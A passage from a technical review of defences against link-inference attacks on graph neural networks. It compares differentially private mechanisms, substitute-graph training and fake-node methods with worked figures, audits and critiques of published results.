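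Returning only labels is at least as private as using GRID, since anyone who receives GRID's answers can read the labels from them. It also adds no computation time. GRID is worth considering only if callers need probabilities and can tolerate changes to them.

Returning fewer classes may be a useful compromise. Agbaje and Olufowobi tested this on pairs of Cora nodes with the same predicted class, where matching labels can't help the attacker. The attack used cosine distance and their method of rescaling predictions within each class, with one false alarm allowed per thousand unlinked pairs. It found 5.4 per cent of the links from the top three classes, 4.5 per cent from the top two, and about 0.1 per cent, the same as guessing, from the top class and its probability. With full vectors, it found 23 per cent against a GCN, 20 per cent against a GAT and 6 per cent against GraphSAGE. A fair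 test of GRID would include these options, with the same attack and false-positive rate.

The same lower limit applies to any later defence that keeps the labels. *PriGraph* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also adds crafted noise to a trained model's outputs, but is designed to hide both links and which nodes were in the training data. It uses an auxiliary classifier to guide the defence and a generator to find the smallest change that makes the attacks less accurate while preserving the model's performance. The paper reports that both kinds of attack became much less accurate. As with GRID, an owner would need to check how well the noise works against an attacker who has trained on defended outputs.

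A defence can hide more if it is able to change labels. Fu, Hong and colleagues tested six differentially private methods against attacks that try to recover a whole graph. They found that GAP hid the links effectively and attributed this to its ability to change the order of the classes as well as their probabilities, but they judged none of the six satisfactory overall. GRID can reorder the less likely classes but never replaces the top one.

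## Differential privacy for links

Unlike GRID, edge differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn about a single link, whatever method they use. The limit comes from randomness that the owner adds before the links can affect an answer. In sparse graphs, this randomness can greatly reduce accuracy.

### What the guarantee covers

Take two graphs, G and G′, that have the same nodes and differ in exactly one link. A randomised procedure M, such as adding noise to a graph and training a model on the result, provides ε-edge differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

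Pr[M(G) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(G′) ∈ S]

Under differential privacy for links, adding or removing one link changes the probability of anything the attacker sees by at most a factor of e^ε, which is 2.7 when ε is 1, 148 when ε is 5 and 2,981 when ε is 8. DP-SGD offers the same kind of limit for training records, but it protects only the weights, and a GNN also uses private links when it answers a query.

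The factor applies to the attacker's odds. An attacker who already thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that two people are in contact could raise that estimate to at most 54 per cent when ε is 1, and to at most 98 per cent when ε is 5.

Node differential privacy is stricter than edge differential privacy because it compares graphs that differ in one node and all its links, so it also hides whether a person is in the graph. Edge differential privacy can approach this protection only with a very small privacy budget. If nobody has more than 100 links, a budget of 0.01 per link adds up to at most 1 for all of one person's links, but a budget that small would leave a model almost nothing to learn from. Wu, Long and colleagues use edge differential privacy because in their setting Bob already has the node data and only Alice's links are secret.

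### EdgeRand: flipping entries at random

EdgeRand, which Wu, Long and colleagues adapted from earlier work on clustering, adds noise to the adjacency matrix before training.

1. Go through every pair of nodes once.
2. With probability 1 − s, keep the pair's true entry.
3. Otherwise, replace the entry with the result of a fair coin toss.
4. Copy the result to the matching entry on the other side of the diagonal.

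An entry changes only if the coin gives the opposite value, so the probability that it changes is s/2. The privacy budget ε is ln(2/s − 1), so this probability equals 1/(1 + exp(ε)), or 27 per cent when ε is 1.

Suppose the owner applies this to the four-person path A–B–C–D, and the flips delete B–C and add A–D. The owner then trains and runs the model on A–B, C–D and A–D. Bob can query it as often as he likes, and if the model has one layer, LinkTeller will recover exactly those three links. But A–D isn't real, and Bob can't tell from the answers which links the flips created. If he believed beforehand that half the pairs were linked, he should now be 73 per cent sure of each link he finds.

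Perturbing the graph once covers unlimited queries because everything the model computes depends on the private links only through the noisy graph, and further computation cannot weaken the privacy guarantee. The same reasoning applies to a model that trains on one graph and answers queries about another. If the two graphs have no links in common, the owner can perturb each with the same ε without adding the privacy budgets together.

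The protection depends on reusing the same noisy graph. If the owner draws fresh noise every night with ε = 1, the total privacy budget over 30 nights is 30. An attacker who compares those nights can tell real links from false ones, because real links appear on about 73 per cent of nights and false ones on about 27 per cent. Redrawing only the pairs that have changed doesn't solve the problem, since any visible change would then indicate a real one. EdgeRand therefore suits a fixed graph, or one that only gains new nodes, better than one whose existing links keep changing.

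### What the flips do to a sparse graph

In a graph with 4,000 nodes and a density of 0.1 per cent, the average node has four neighbours and almost 4,000 non-neighbours. Each non-neighbour has its own chance of becoming a false link.

| ε | Chance of a flip (%) | Real neighbours left | False neighbours added | Share of noisy links that are real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9 | 2.9 | 1,074 | 0.3 |
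| 3 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 189 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 4.0 | 27 | 13 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 75 |

*Expected values for an average node under EdgeRand.*

The last column gives the precision of an attacker who recovers the noisy graph. It is also the share of each node's neighbourhood that carries useful information for the model. When ε is 5, a GCN averages each node's features with those of four real neighbours and 27 false ones, so all the averages drift towards the average for the whole graph. When ε is 8, most of the neighbours are real, but in a graph this sparse, any ε that gives the model a mostly correct graph also gives the attacker one.

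The extra links also take up memory. Flickr has about 89,000 nodes and 900,000 links, and EdgeRand would give it roughly a billion links at ε = 1. Wu, Long and colleagues ran out of memory on an 11-gigabyte graphics card at every ε from 1 to 4.

### LapGraph: keeping the largest entries

They designed LapGraph to keep the noisy graph sparse.

1. Spend 1 per cent of the privacy budget on counting the links, and add Laplace noise to the count. Call the result T.
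2. Spend the rest on adding Laplace noise to every entry above the diagonal of the adjacency matrix.
3. Make links of the T largest entries and set all the others to zero.

The noise in the link count has little effect on a large graph. At ε = 1, the noise is typically about 100, compared with 8,000 links in the example above. The noisy graph therefore has about as many links as the real one, but most of the noisy graph's links can still be false.

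| ε | EdgeRand: real / false neighbours | LapGraph: real / false neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 / 1,074 | 0.01 / 4.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 / 189 | 0.1 / 3.9 |
| 5 | 4.0 / 27 | 0.5 / 3.5 |
| 8 | 4.0 / 1.3 | 2.8 / 1.2 |

*Expected values for an average node in the same graph.*

At ε = 5, about 12 per cent of LapGraph's links are real, almost the same share as EdgeRand's. But LapGraph drops seven-eighths of the real links to stay sparse, while EdgeRand keeps nearly all of them. This fits the tests by Wu, Long and colleagues, in which, at large values of ε, EdgeRand usually gave more accurate models and LapGraph gave better protection against LinkTeller.

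### How precise an attack can be

They also prove a limit that applies to any mechanism with ε-edge differential privacy. If an attacker examines a set of nodes whose graph density is k, the expected precision is at most

exp(ε) · k

A random guess is right with probability k, and the guarantee limits an attacker's precision to exp(ε) times k. At a density k of 0.1 per cent, the limit is 0.3 per cent when ε is 1 and 15 per cent when ε is 5. When ε is 8, it is 298 per cent, which is no constraint because precision cannot exceed 100 per cent. To hold an attacker to twice the precision of random guessing, ε can be at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

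Working with odds instead of probabilities gives a tighter limit that never exceeds 100 per cent:

exp(ε)k / (1 − k + exp(ε)k)

For the same density, this gives limits of 0.3, 13 and 75 per cent, the same as the shares of links in EdgeRand's noisy graph that are real. An attacker who treats every link in that graph as real therefore reaches the limit.

Both versions assume that the attacker initially considers every pair equally likely to be linked and that links are independent of one another. Wu, Long and colleagues' proof makes these assumptions by having Alice pick the graph at random from all possible graphs. Real networks don't meet them, so the limit describes what the noisy entry for one pair can reveal, and an attacker with other clues may do better.

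### What LinkTeller could still recover

Wu, Long and colleagues tested both mechanisms at ten privacy budgets, from ε = 1 to ε = 10, on the Twitch, PPI and Flickr graphs. For each budget they perturbed the graph, trained a GCN on it and attacked that GCN with LinkTeller. They compared each private model's accuracy with that of an unprotected GCN and an ordinary neural network that did not use the links.

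At small privacy budgets, LinkTeller's F1 score fell almost to zero. At large ones, it came close to its score against the unprotected model. The researchers conclude that the mechanisms don't always withstand the attack when ε is above 5. Links between people with few contacts were better protected than links between people with many. The researchers attribute this to the noise, which is independent for each entry and so affects a node with few links more. The base rate is a simpler explanation, as the tighter limit shows for their samples of Russian Twitch users.

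| Users sampled | Pairs with a link (%) | LinkTeller without a defence | Limit at ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5 links each | 0.017 | 78.7 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 16 |
| All users | 0.43 | 71.8 | 1.2 | 8 | 39 | 83 |
| At least 10 links each | 1.4 | 89.7 | 3.7 | 22 | 68 | 94 |

*Precision in per cent. The third column is from Wu, Long and colleagues, and the limits follow from the densities they report.*

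At ε = 7, the limits for the last two groups are above what LinkTeller achieved with no defence, so the guarantee does not limit the attack on those groups. For users with few links, the same budget still rules out most of the attack. An owner who picks ε from a graph's average density will therefore give its best-connected members much weaker protection than ε suggests.

Wu, Long and colleagues tested whether protecting links worsens predictions more for poorly connected users. They sorted nodes by their number of links and found that accuracy didn't fall faster for nodes with few links as ε shrank. Perhaps the model was already relying mainly on those nodes' own features.

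How much accuracy the owner can give up for privacy depends on how much the links contributed. Where the unprotected GCN was far better than the network without links, a careful choice of ε could keep some of the gain and still weaken the attack, as with ε = 7 for Russian users with few links. In most tests, however, the GCN was only slightly better, and any ε that stopped LinkTeller made the private model much less accurate. PPI had no such trade-off, because ignoring the links gave better predictions anyway. On the British Twitch network, accuracy rose slightly with more noise, probably because the model had trained on the much denser Spanish network and the noise stopped it relying too heavily on that network's structure.

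### Why a similarity-based attack may hardly notice

Wu, He and colleagues tested the same kind of private GCN against their own attacks on links in the training graph. They judged the defence ineffective because the attacks still worked in most cases, and some models lost accuracy while the attacks on them barely weakened.

This is consistent with the guarantee. The tests used equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs and measured AUC. If the noisy entry for a pair were the attacker's only information, ε-edge differential privacy would allow an AUC of up to exp(ε)/(1 + exp(ε)), which is 0.73 at ε = 1 and 0.88 at ε = 2. The 0-hop attack reached at most 0.88 without a defence, so the guarantee at ε = 2 need not reduce it at all.

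The attacker also has clues that noise in the links can't remove, such as the tendency of people with similar features to know each other. To find out how much of the remaining leak comes from the links, the model's owner can try the same attack on a network trained and run without them. If the attack works equally well there, lowering ε will damage the model without making the links safer.

### Adding noise to sums instead of links

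EdgeRand has to randomise an entry for every pair of nodes, which is eight million entries in the 4,000-node example. Other methods hide links by adding noise to a smaller set of numbers that the model computes from the graph.

GAP adds noise during aggregation, the step in which each node collects its neighbours' data. It rescales every node's vector to length 1, adds up the vectors of each node's neighbours and adds Gaussian noise to each sum. One link can change the sum at either end by at most 1, so the noise only has to hide a change of that size. If the owner stores the noisy sums, callers can query the model repeatedly without weakening the privacy guarantee. Each extra layer needs another round of noise, so the layers have to share the privacy budget. Because the noise is Gaussian, the guarantee also includes a small allowance δ, as with DP-SGD.

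A simplified version of GAP with one feature shows how the loss of accuracy depends on the number of neighbours. Suppose each neighbour contributes a number between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, and the owner uses Laplace noise. A link affects two sums by up to 1 each, so at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 2.8. This is larger than the sum for a node with four neighbours, which is about 2, but only about 6 per cent of the sum for a node with 100 neighbours, which is about 50. GAP should therefore lose little accuracy on dense social networks and much more on sparse citation graphs like Cora, which may help to explain the low accuracy that Lou and colleagues measured with GAP at ε = 1.

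LPGNet first uses an ordinary neural network to predict each node's class from its features alone. It then counts how many of the node's neighbours fall into each predicted class, so a document whose four neighbours are all in the same class might have the counts (4, 0, 0). LPGNet adds Laplace noise to these counts and feeds them to another network along with the features. The noise in each count would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 at ε = 1 and about 0.35 at ε = 8. LPGNet can repeat the step with better predictions, but the repetitions must share the privacy budget. Its accuracy generally falls between that of a network without links and that of an unprotected GCN, and on most of the datasets in its developers' tests it did better than adding noise to the adjacency matrix.

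Eclipse uses the fact that a few broad patterns, such as large communities, account for much of a typical adjacency matrix. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into patterns and gives each one a strength, called its singular value. Eclipse keeps the strongest patterns, drops the rest and adds noise to the strengths. This takes far fewer random numbers than altering every entry. Eclipse's largest reported accuracy gains over earlier private methods came at budgets below 4. However, dropping the weaker patterns removes links that don't fit the broad structure. The patterns also come from the private graph, and noise in their strengths can't hide what the patterns reveal. An owner should check that the privacy proof covers both the patterns and their strengths before relying on the stated ε.

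### EdgeRefine and the question of what the links add

Another approach is to clean up the noisy graph. *EdgeRefine* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a client who wants to train a model on someone else's server without trusting the server with the links.

1. The client flips entries of the adjacency matrix at random, as in EdgeRand, and sends the noisy graph to the server.
2. For every pair of nodes, the server divides the number of neighbours they share by the number they have between them. This ratio is the pair's Jaccard similarity.
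3. The server groups pairs with similar ratios and uses the share of noisy links in each group to estimate how likely its pairs are to be linked.
4. It keeps a fixed number of the likeliest pairs. A share exp(ε)/(1 + exp(ε)) comes from pairs that are linked in the noisy graph, and the rest from pairs that aren't, in case the flips deleted some real links.

Cleaning uses no additional privacy budget if it relies only on the noisy graph. Ding and colleagues report accuracy close to that of an unprotected model on ACM and DBLP, two of their four datasets, for budgets from 0.5 to 3.5. On Cora, a GCN scored 72 to 73 per cent over the same range, a little over four-fifths of its unprotected accuracy.

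By default, however, the server keeps only 1 per cent as many links as the original graph. On DBLP, that is 35 links among 4,057 authors, so at least 98 per cent of the nodes have no neighbours left. The model must be making nearly all its predictions from the features alone. Raising the number of links usually made the model worse.

| Links kept on Cora | GAT | GCN | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 75.0 | 71.1 | 67.4 |
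| 52 (default) | 75.1 | 71.8 | 70.4 |
| 263 | 74.8 | 71.6 | 69.4 |
| 527 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.4 |
| 2,639 | 66.5 | 67.8 | 56.2 |

*Accuracy in per cent at ε = 2, from Ding and colleagues. GIN is another GNN design. Cora has 5,278 links in their version.*

If most links in the cleaned graph were real, accuracy should rise as the server kept more of them, so the decline suggests that most of the extra links are false. The main comparison leaves out a network without links, which would show whether the 52 links help at all. An owner who sees similar results should try that network first, which would also avoid EdgeRefine's preparation time of 5 to 18 minutes on DBLP.

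The low accuracy that Ding and colleagues report for LapGraph is also weak evidence of how well the method works, because their tests probably skipped the step that discards the smaller entries. They list LapGraph's density on DBLP at ε = 3.5 as about 3 per cent, or roughly 240,000 links. The real graph has 3,528, and LapGraph as Wu, Long and colleagues define it would keep about that many. EdgeRand would produce a density of almost exactly 3 per cent.

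### When attackers can add nodes

Edge differential privacy can also protect existing links against node injection. If the owner attaches an attacker's new node to the stored noisy graph, the node's influence spreads only along noisy links, and the attacker recovers a list of neighbours from the noisy graph. The protection weakens if the service recomputes the noise when a new member joins, because the attacker can then observe the same links twice with independent noise.

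One-node-one-edge differential privacy is designed to counter this attack. It treats two graphs as neighbours if one of them has an extra node attached by a single link, which is the change an attacker makes to test one target. The predictions after the new node arrives must be nearly as likely as they would have been without it, so the attacker can't rely on a change to identify the target's contacts. The reported loss of utility is low, averaging about 3.2 per cent, but the loss at a particular privacy budget may differ from that average. The guarantee also weakens as an attacker adds more nodes. With ε = 1 for each, ten new nodes can change the probability of a given set of predictions by a factor of up to exp(10), or about 22,000.

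### What the guarantee leaves out

Edge privacy hides the contribution of one link while everything else stays the same, but the link may still be easy to guess from the rest of the graph. Suppose two people in the 4,000-node example have 20 friends in common. At ε = 5, EdgeRand would keep about 19.7 of those shared friends on average, while two typical strangers would share about 0.2. Even if the flips delete the link between them, anyone looking at the noisy graph would suspect that the two people were linked. For pairs like this, an attacker can exceed the 13 per cent precision limit, because that limit assumes that links are independent.

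Groups of links get weaker protection than single links. If two graphs differ in five links, the probability of a given output can differ by a factor of up to exp(5ε). A budget of 1 therefore protects a newcomer's links to a family of five no better than a budget of 5 protects a single link. Larger patterns get hardly any protection, which is one reason these methods can leave the graph's overall shape visible.

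Mistakes in the code can also break the guarantee without affecting accuracy.

- If a program flips the two matching entries of the adjacency matrix separately, the attacker gets two independent looks at each link, and the real budget is 2ε.
- If the owner trains on the noisy graph but answers queries with the true one, LinkTeller can read the true links from the answers.
- If the attacker learns the seed of the random number generator, they can reproduce the flips and undo them.

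A subtler problem with EdgeRefine's published procedure is that the server sets the number of links to keep from the exact number in the private graph. At the default setting, adding one link usually leaves the number kept unchanged, but raises it by one whenever the total reaches a multiple of 100. In those cases the size of the cleaned graph reveals with certainty which of two neighbouring graphs it came from, which violates ε-differential privacy for every finite ε. The owner could fix this as LapGraph does, by using a small part of the privacy budget for a noisy count of the links.

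### Auditing the stated budget

An audit can catch some of these mistakes by measuring how much privacy a program loses in practice. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (Fatima, Limnios and colleagues, 2026) tests two programs that release a private version of a graph. One uses randomised response, the same kind of flipping as EdgeRand. The other, PrivGraph, divides the nodes into communities and rebuilds the graph from noisy counts of the links within and between them.

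1. Choose a link and make two copies of the graph, one with it and one without.
2. Run the program 10,000 times on each copy.
3. Train an attack on most of the outputs to tell which copy each came from.
4. Run the attack on the remaining outputs. Calculate its true-positive rate (how often it correctly says that the link was present) and its false-positive rate.
5. Calculate ln(true-positive rate / false-positive rate), and the matching figure for outputs where the attack says the link was absent. The larger of the two is the privacy loss.

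If the program provides ε-edge differential privacy, the true loss can't exceed ε. To allow for chance, Fatima and colleagues use cautious confidence limits for both rates, which gives a lower bound on the loss. They audited 30 links in each of two small networks. One consists of friendships in a karate club (34 people, 78 links), and the other of emails within one department of a research institution (101 people, 745 links).

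They used three attacks. The simplest checks whether the chosen link appears in the output. The other two ignore that entry and look for traces of the link in its surroundings, using either standard measures, such as the number of shared neighbours, or a GNN.

| Stated ε | Randomised response, the link itself | PrivGraph, the link itself | PrivGraph, surroundings (GNN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
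| 2 | 1.89 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 4.59 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 6.30 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

*Average lower bound on the privacy loss for the karate club, from Fatima and colleagues.*

Randomised response leaked almost as much as its budget allowed, so an owner can't treat a large ε as a cautious overestimate of the leak. An attack that ignored the chosen entry found almost nothing, because randomised response flips each entry independently. PrivGraph leaked far less than its budget allowed, but some of the leak was around the chosen entry, where the GNN found more of it than the standard measures did. On the email network, none of the attacks found any leak from PrivGraph.

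A low result in an attack test doesn't prove that a program is safe, and this audit covered only 30 of the 745 email links. The number of test outputs also limits how large a loss the audit can show. With 2,000 from each copy, even an attack that never made a mistake could show a loss of only about 6.3, which is why the figure for ε = 15 is no higher. Confirming a loss of 8 would take about 11,000 from each copy.

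A result slightly above the stated ε isn't proof of a fault either. For randomised response at ε = 5, the highest of the 30 bounds on the karate club was 5.02. Each bound has a small chance of being too high, so one or two in 30 may exceed the true value by chance. An owner who gets such a result should repeat the audit on the same link with fresh outputs. If the bound stays above ε, the program isn't providing the stated privacy.

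## Training on an altered or substitute graph

A defender can also change the graph the model trains on, or the training itself, so that the finished model depends less on the real links. Of three recent defences that do this, one replaces every real link, another adds fake nodes, and the third penalises the model during training for revealing links. Unlike edge differential privacy, none of them guarantees a limit on what an attacker can learn, so the evidence for them comes from tests.

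### Rebuilding the whole graph

Fu, Hong and colleagues designed their defence against an attacker who wants to recover the whole graph rather than a few links. The attacker extends the pairwise attacks by scoring every pair of nodes on similarity or influence, then keeping as many of the top-scoring pairs as the graph has links. The attacker knows the nodes, their features and roughly how many links there are (exactly how many, in the tests), and can query the model without limit.

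The researchers measure topology privacy leakage, which is

links in both graphs / links in either graph

where one graph is real and the other is the attacker's guess. In the two-layer version of the four-person path A–B–C–D, LinkTeller guessed A–B, B–C and B–D. Two of those links are real, and the two graphs contain four different links between them, so the leakage is 2/4, or 50 per cent. Precision and recall are both 67 per cent. When the attacker guesses the right number of links, a precision of p gives a leakage of p/(2 − p), so this score always looks lower than precision unless the attack is perfect or fails completely.

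The main tests used subgraphs of 100 nodes, each grown outwards from a random starting node. Against an undefended two-layer GCN, the similarity-based attack scored 28 per cent on Cora, which means that about 42 per cent of the guessed links were real. The influence-based attack scored 100 per cent on all the datasets, and did so again on the whole graph, where the similarity-based attacks fell to between 6 and 11 per cent. The influence-based attacker could also use its copy of Cora to identify every community and the 100 best-connected nodes without error.

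The perfect score depends on the attacker being able to add nodes to the graph, which the list of attacker capabilities does not include. Fu and colleagues used Link-Infiltrator, which adds such nodes. Only the similarity-based results apply to a service that looks up stored predictions.

### How six private methods fared

Fu and colleagues ran the same attacks against six methods that provide edge differential privacy, all with a privacy budget of ε = 7.

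| Method | Leakage, Cora | Accuracy, Cora | Leakage, Emory | Accuracy, Emory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 83.4 | 100 | 90.7 |
| EdgeRand | 96.2 | 74.0 | 99.0 | 89.1 |
| LapGraph | 72.2 | 61.6 | 95.3 | 87.1 |
| Eclipse | 29.5 | 72.5 | 27.4 | 83.8 |
| LPGNet | 24.7 | 70.1 | 19.4 | 71.4 |
| PrivGraph | 13.4 | 43.9 | 17.1 | 50.4 |
| GAP | 4.6 | 59.5 | 13.9 | 68.0 |

*Percentages for GCNs, from Fu and colleagues. Leakage is the highest of three attacks. Emory is a social network.*

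They conclude that each method either leaks too much or loses too much accuracy. For EdgeRand and LapGraph, they blame noise that leaves the ranking of node pairs largely unchanged. The size of the privacy budget, ε, explains EdgeRand's result more simply. A 100-node subgraph of Cora has about 160 links among 4,950 pairs. At ε = 7, EdgeRand adds only four or five false links to it, so an attacker who read the noisy graph perfectly would score about 95 per cent. At ε = 5, the same calculation gives 71 per cent, which matches the measured score. EdgeRand therefore met its guarantee, but at ε = 7 that guarantee gives very little protection to a dense group of nodes.

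### Replacing every real link

The Private Graph Reconstruction (PGR) defence trains the final model on a substitute graph that has the same nodes and features but none of the real links.

1. Train an ordinary GNN on the real graph and record the labels it predicts for the unlabelled nodes.
2. Make a new graph with the same nodes and no links, and train a second model on it.
3. Update the second model's weights by one training step, using the known labels.
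4. For every pair of nodes, calculate how a link between them would change the second model's error in reproducing the labels from step 1.
5. Rule out all the pairs that have a real link. Of the rest, add the link that should reduce the error most.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the substitute graph has the number of links that the owner chose.

Step 4 uses a meta-gradient, which measures how a new link would change the predictions both directly and through its effect on the latest weight update. An ordinary gradient would measure only the direct effect, with the weights fixed. In principle the owner should retrain the second model fully after each new link, but a single training step gave almost the same leakage and accuracy.

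In the four-person path, PGR could add only the links A–C, A–D and B–D, none of which would be useful because each joins people from different classes. A large sparse graph offers far more choice, since more than 99.8 per cent of the pairs in Cora have no link. For very dense graphs, Fu and colleagues let the substitute keep a set share of real links. In their tests on Cora and Citeseer, leakage rose steadily with that share, while accuracy hardly changed.

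| Dataset | Random guessing | Similarity-based attack | Influence-based attack | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1.7 | 28.1 → 3.0 | 100 → 0.8 | 0.00 |
| Citeseer | 1.6 | 17.3 → 4.2 | 100 → 1.1 | 0.00 |
| Emory | 10.1 | 17.6 → 12.5 | 100 → 9.3 | 0.38 |

*Leakage before and after PGR for GCNs, in per cent, from Fu and colleagues. Accuracy loss is a percentage of the original accuracy.*

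On LastFM, the highest leakage after the defence was 6.1 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent for random guessing, and accuracy stayed at 81.75 per cent. The results for GATs and GraphSAGE were similar. The study's introduction gives the largest accuracy loss as 0.1 per cent, but the detailed results include a loss of 0.87 per cent for GraphSAGE on Emory. Both figures are small compared with the losses in the previous table.

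### Why accuracy barely moved

On Cora, Citeseer and LastFM, the defended GCN matched the original's accuracy to two decimal places. Two models trained on entirely different graphs would rarely do that by chance, so the defended model probably copied nearly all of the original's labels. Step 4 rewards it for reproducing the predicted labels of the unlabelled nodes, and Fu and colleagues measured accuracy on those same nodes. The result therefore shows that PGR can preserve existing predictions, but not how well the model would classify nodes added later.

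A much simpler model could also reproduce the original model's labels. On Citeseer, a substitute graph with 30 per cent as many links as the original was enough for comparable accuracy. That is about 1,420 links among 3,327 nodes, which leaves at least 487 nodes with no neighbours. An owner should first try training an ordinary network, which sees only the features, to copy the labels. If it does as well, the owner doesn't need to build a substitute graph.

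### What a graph without the real links can still reveal

An attacker may still be able to infer a link after it has been removed from a graph. *Learning-based Privacy-Preserving Graph Publishing Against Sensitive Link Inference Attacks* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies graphs published without some of their sensitive links. In the Cora dataset, the two ends of a hidden link were still only 3.2 steps apart on average, compared with 7.0 for unlinked pairs, so the missing links could be inferred from the remaining ones. The paper's defence learns a new graph by training it against a simulated attacker, while keeping it close to the original.

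PGR removes this clue by dropping all the real links at once, but the labels remain. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserved Link Prediction via Condensed Graphs* (2025) describes the same problem for condensed graphs, which are synthetic graphs that replace a real one in training. Almost all the condensation methods tested made links harder to infer than the original data did, but the condensed graphs still contained label information that an attacker could use to train a detector for the original links.

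Fu and colleagues' pairwise tests, which used equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, fit this account. On Cora, PGR cut the accuracy of the influence-based attack from 100 to 49.7 per cent, no better than guessing. The accuracy of the similarity-based attack fell only from 84.9 to 66.1 per cent. The lower figure probably still understates the leak, because PGR, like GRID, leaves labels unchanged, so the label-matching attack should remain about 80 per cent accurate on Cora. The whole-graph score barely reflects this weakness because the label-matching attack can't rank the pairs whose labels match.

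Protection against influence-based attacks depends on which graph the service uses to answer queries. PGR trains and scores its second model on the substitute graph, and the near-zero leakage makes sense only if that graph also produced the answers. When the service answers from the substitute graph, an attacker who adds a node sees its influence spread along synthetic links. Answering from the real graph would undo the protection, as it would with a noisy graph. Connecting new users to the substitute graph by their real friendships would also expose those friendships.

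### When the attacker knows about PGR

Fu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows that the substitute graph contains no real links. The attacker first runs an ordinary attack to recover the substitute graph, then excludes those pairs and attacks again. This raised leakage by at most 0.4 percentage points. The small gain is unsurprising because a substitute for the full Cora graph with 90 per cent as many links as the original rules out only about 4,900 of 3.7 million pairs. As with GRID, a stronger attacker would run the defence on a shadow dataset and train on the results.

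A leaked copy of the substitute graph would be more dangerous. At each step, PGR adds the most helpful link that isn't in the original graph. Someone who had the substitute graph, the features, the labels and the starting weights could repeat the calculation. If PGR skipped a pair that scored better than the one it chose, that pair must be linked in the original graph. The owner therefore needs to keep the substitute graph as secret as the original.

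A variant called DP-PGR adds edge differential privacy. It takes the labels for step 1 from a differentially private model. If that model was trained on a noisy graph, DP-PGR excludes the links in the noisy graph instead of the real ones. If the private method adds noise to sums, as GAP does, there is no noisy graph, so DP-PGR drops this exclusion rule and some real links may reappear by chance. The formal proof covers the version without the rule. The version with a noisy graph should also be safe if the labels and the rule use the same noisy graph; otherwise, their privacy budgets add up.

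Fu and colleagues report that combining PGR with Eclipse (DP-PGR) reduced leakage further and kept accuracy comparable to PGR's. The accuracy claim is surprising for Cora, because DP-PGR tries to copy Eclipse's labels, and Eclipse alone was about 72 per cent accurate on that dataset.

### Adding fake nodes

NARGIS, a method by Mostafiz and colleagues, keeps every real link and adds fake nodes whose features the owner adjusts. These nodes are meant to disturb the predictions just enough to confuse someone comparing them. Attackers have also used such nodes to make GNNs give wrong answers.

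1. Divide the graph into clusters and attach one fake node to the central node of each. Sparser graphs get more clusters: 10 for Cora, 20 for Citeseer and 60 for Pubmed.
2. Train the GNN on the enlarged graph.
3. Train a simulated attacker to infer links from the GNN's predictions.
4. Hold the GNN and the attacker fixed, and adjust the fake nodes' features.
5. Repeat steps 2 and 4, ten rounds in all, without retraining the attacker.

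The adjustment in step 4 balances four aims. The first is to make the simulated attacker misjudge links, and the second is to keep a high probability on each node's true class. The other two are both to make the predictions of linked nodes differ, one measured as a difference between probability distributions and the other as correlation distance.

| Model and graph | Defence | Accuracy (%) | AUC of Attack-0 |
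|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE, Citeseer | None | 68.7 | 0.93 |
| | LapGraph, ε = 0.1 | 54.7 | 0.76 |
| | Fake nodes | 58.4 | 0.75 |
| GCN, Pubmed | None | 78.5 | 0.87 |
| | LapGraph, ε = 6 | 45.8 | 0.56 |
| | Fake nodes, tuned for privacy | 54.5 | 0.57 |
| GAT, Citeseer | None | 67.7 | 0.93 |
| | EdgeRand, ε = 6 | 30.0 | 0.68 |
| | Fake nodes, tuned for accuracy | 29.5 | 0.74 |

*Selected results from Mostafiz and colleagues. Attack-0 compares predictions by correlation distance.*

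In the first two cases, the fake nodes protected links about as well as LapGraph and reduced accuracy less. In the third, they protected links less well than EdgeRand at the same accuracy. Even in the better results, the model's accuracy fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, far more than with PGR.

Mostafiz and colleagues report that the method gave the best protection mostly on GraphSAGE and never on GCNs, although they consider its balance of accuracy and privacy better than that of the differentially private methods. It did little against LinkTeller, whose AUC for GraphSAGE on Citeseer fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. The real links still carry influence between nodes, and the training does not discourage this.

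The researchers chose not to retrain the simulated attacker. They explain that a retrained attacker "will always have an answer" to each change in the fake nodes, so the defence would fail to reach its goal. They treat adaptive attackers as outside the scope of the study, but an owner has to take them into account.

### Penalising what each layer reveals

The defence half of *Beyond Homophily* leaves the graph's nodes and links in place and changes what the model learns from them. Zhou and colleagues call it MC-GPB, or MC-GPB+ with an extra term for graphs where linked nodes tend to differ. In each training round, they drop some links at random, so that the model relies less on any one of them, and then minimise

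label error + Σ βₚ d(Âₗ, A) + Σ β_c d(Hₗ, Hₗ₊₁) + Σ βₕ d(Âₗ, A_diff)

Here A is the real adjacency matrix, and Hₗ holds the numbers the model computes for each node in layer l. Âₗ is a guess at the links, made by comparing those numbers for each pair of nodes. The function d measures how closely two matrices are related, and the β values set the weight of each penalty.

The first penalty applies when an attacker could read the links from a layer by comparing nodes. The second discourages each layer from passing on details that aren't needed to predict the labels. The last appears only in MC-GPB+ and repeats the first for A_diff, which has only the links between nodes of different classes.

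Zhou and colleagues report that the defence reduced leakage with only minor losses of accuracy. But for graphs where linked nodes differ, they count any fall in AUC as an improvement, even when the AUC was already below 0.5. The last two columns of the table give the AUC for an attacker who reverses their guesses wherever that works better.

| Graph | AUC before | AUC after | Better direction, before | Better direction, after |
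|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.712 | 0.704 | 0.712 | 0.704 |
| USA (air routes) | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.826 | 0.587 |
| Wisconsin | 0.572 | 0.413 | 0.572 | 0.587 |
| Texas | 0.270 | 0.153 | 0.730 | 0.847 |
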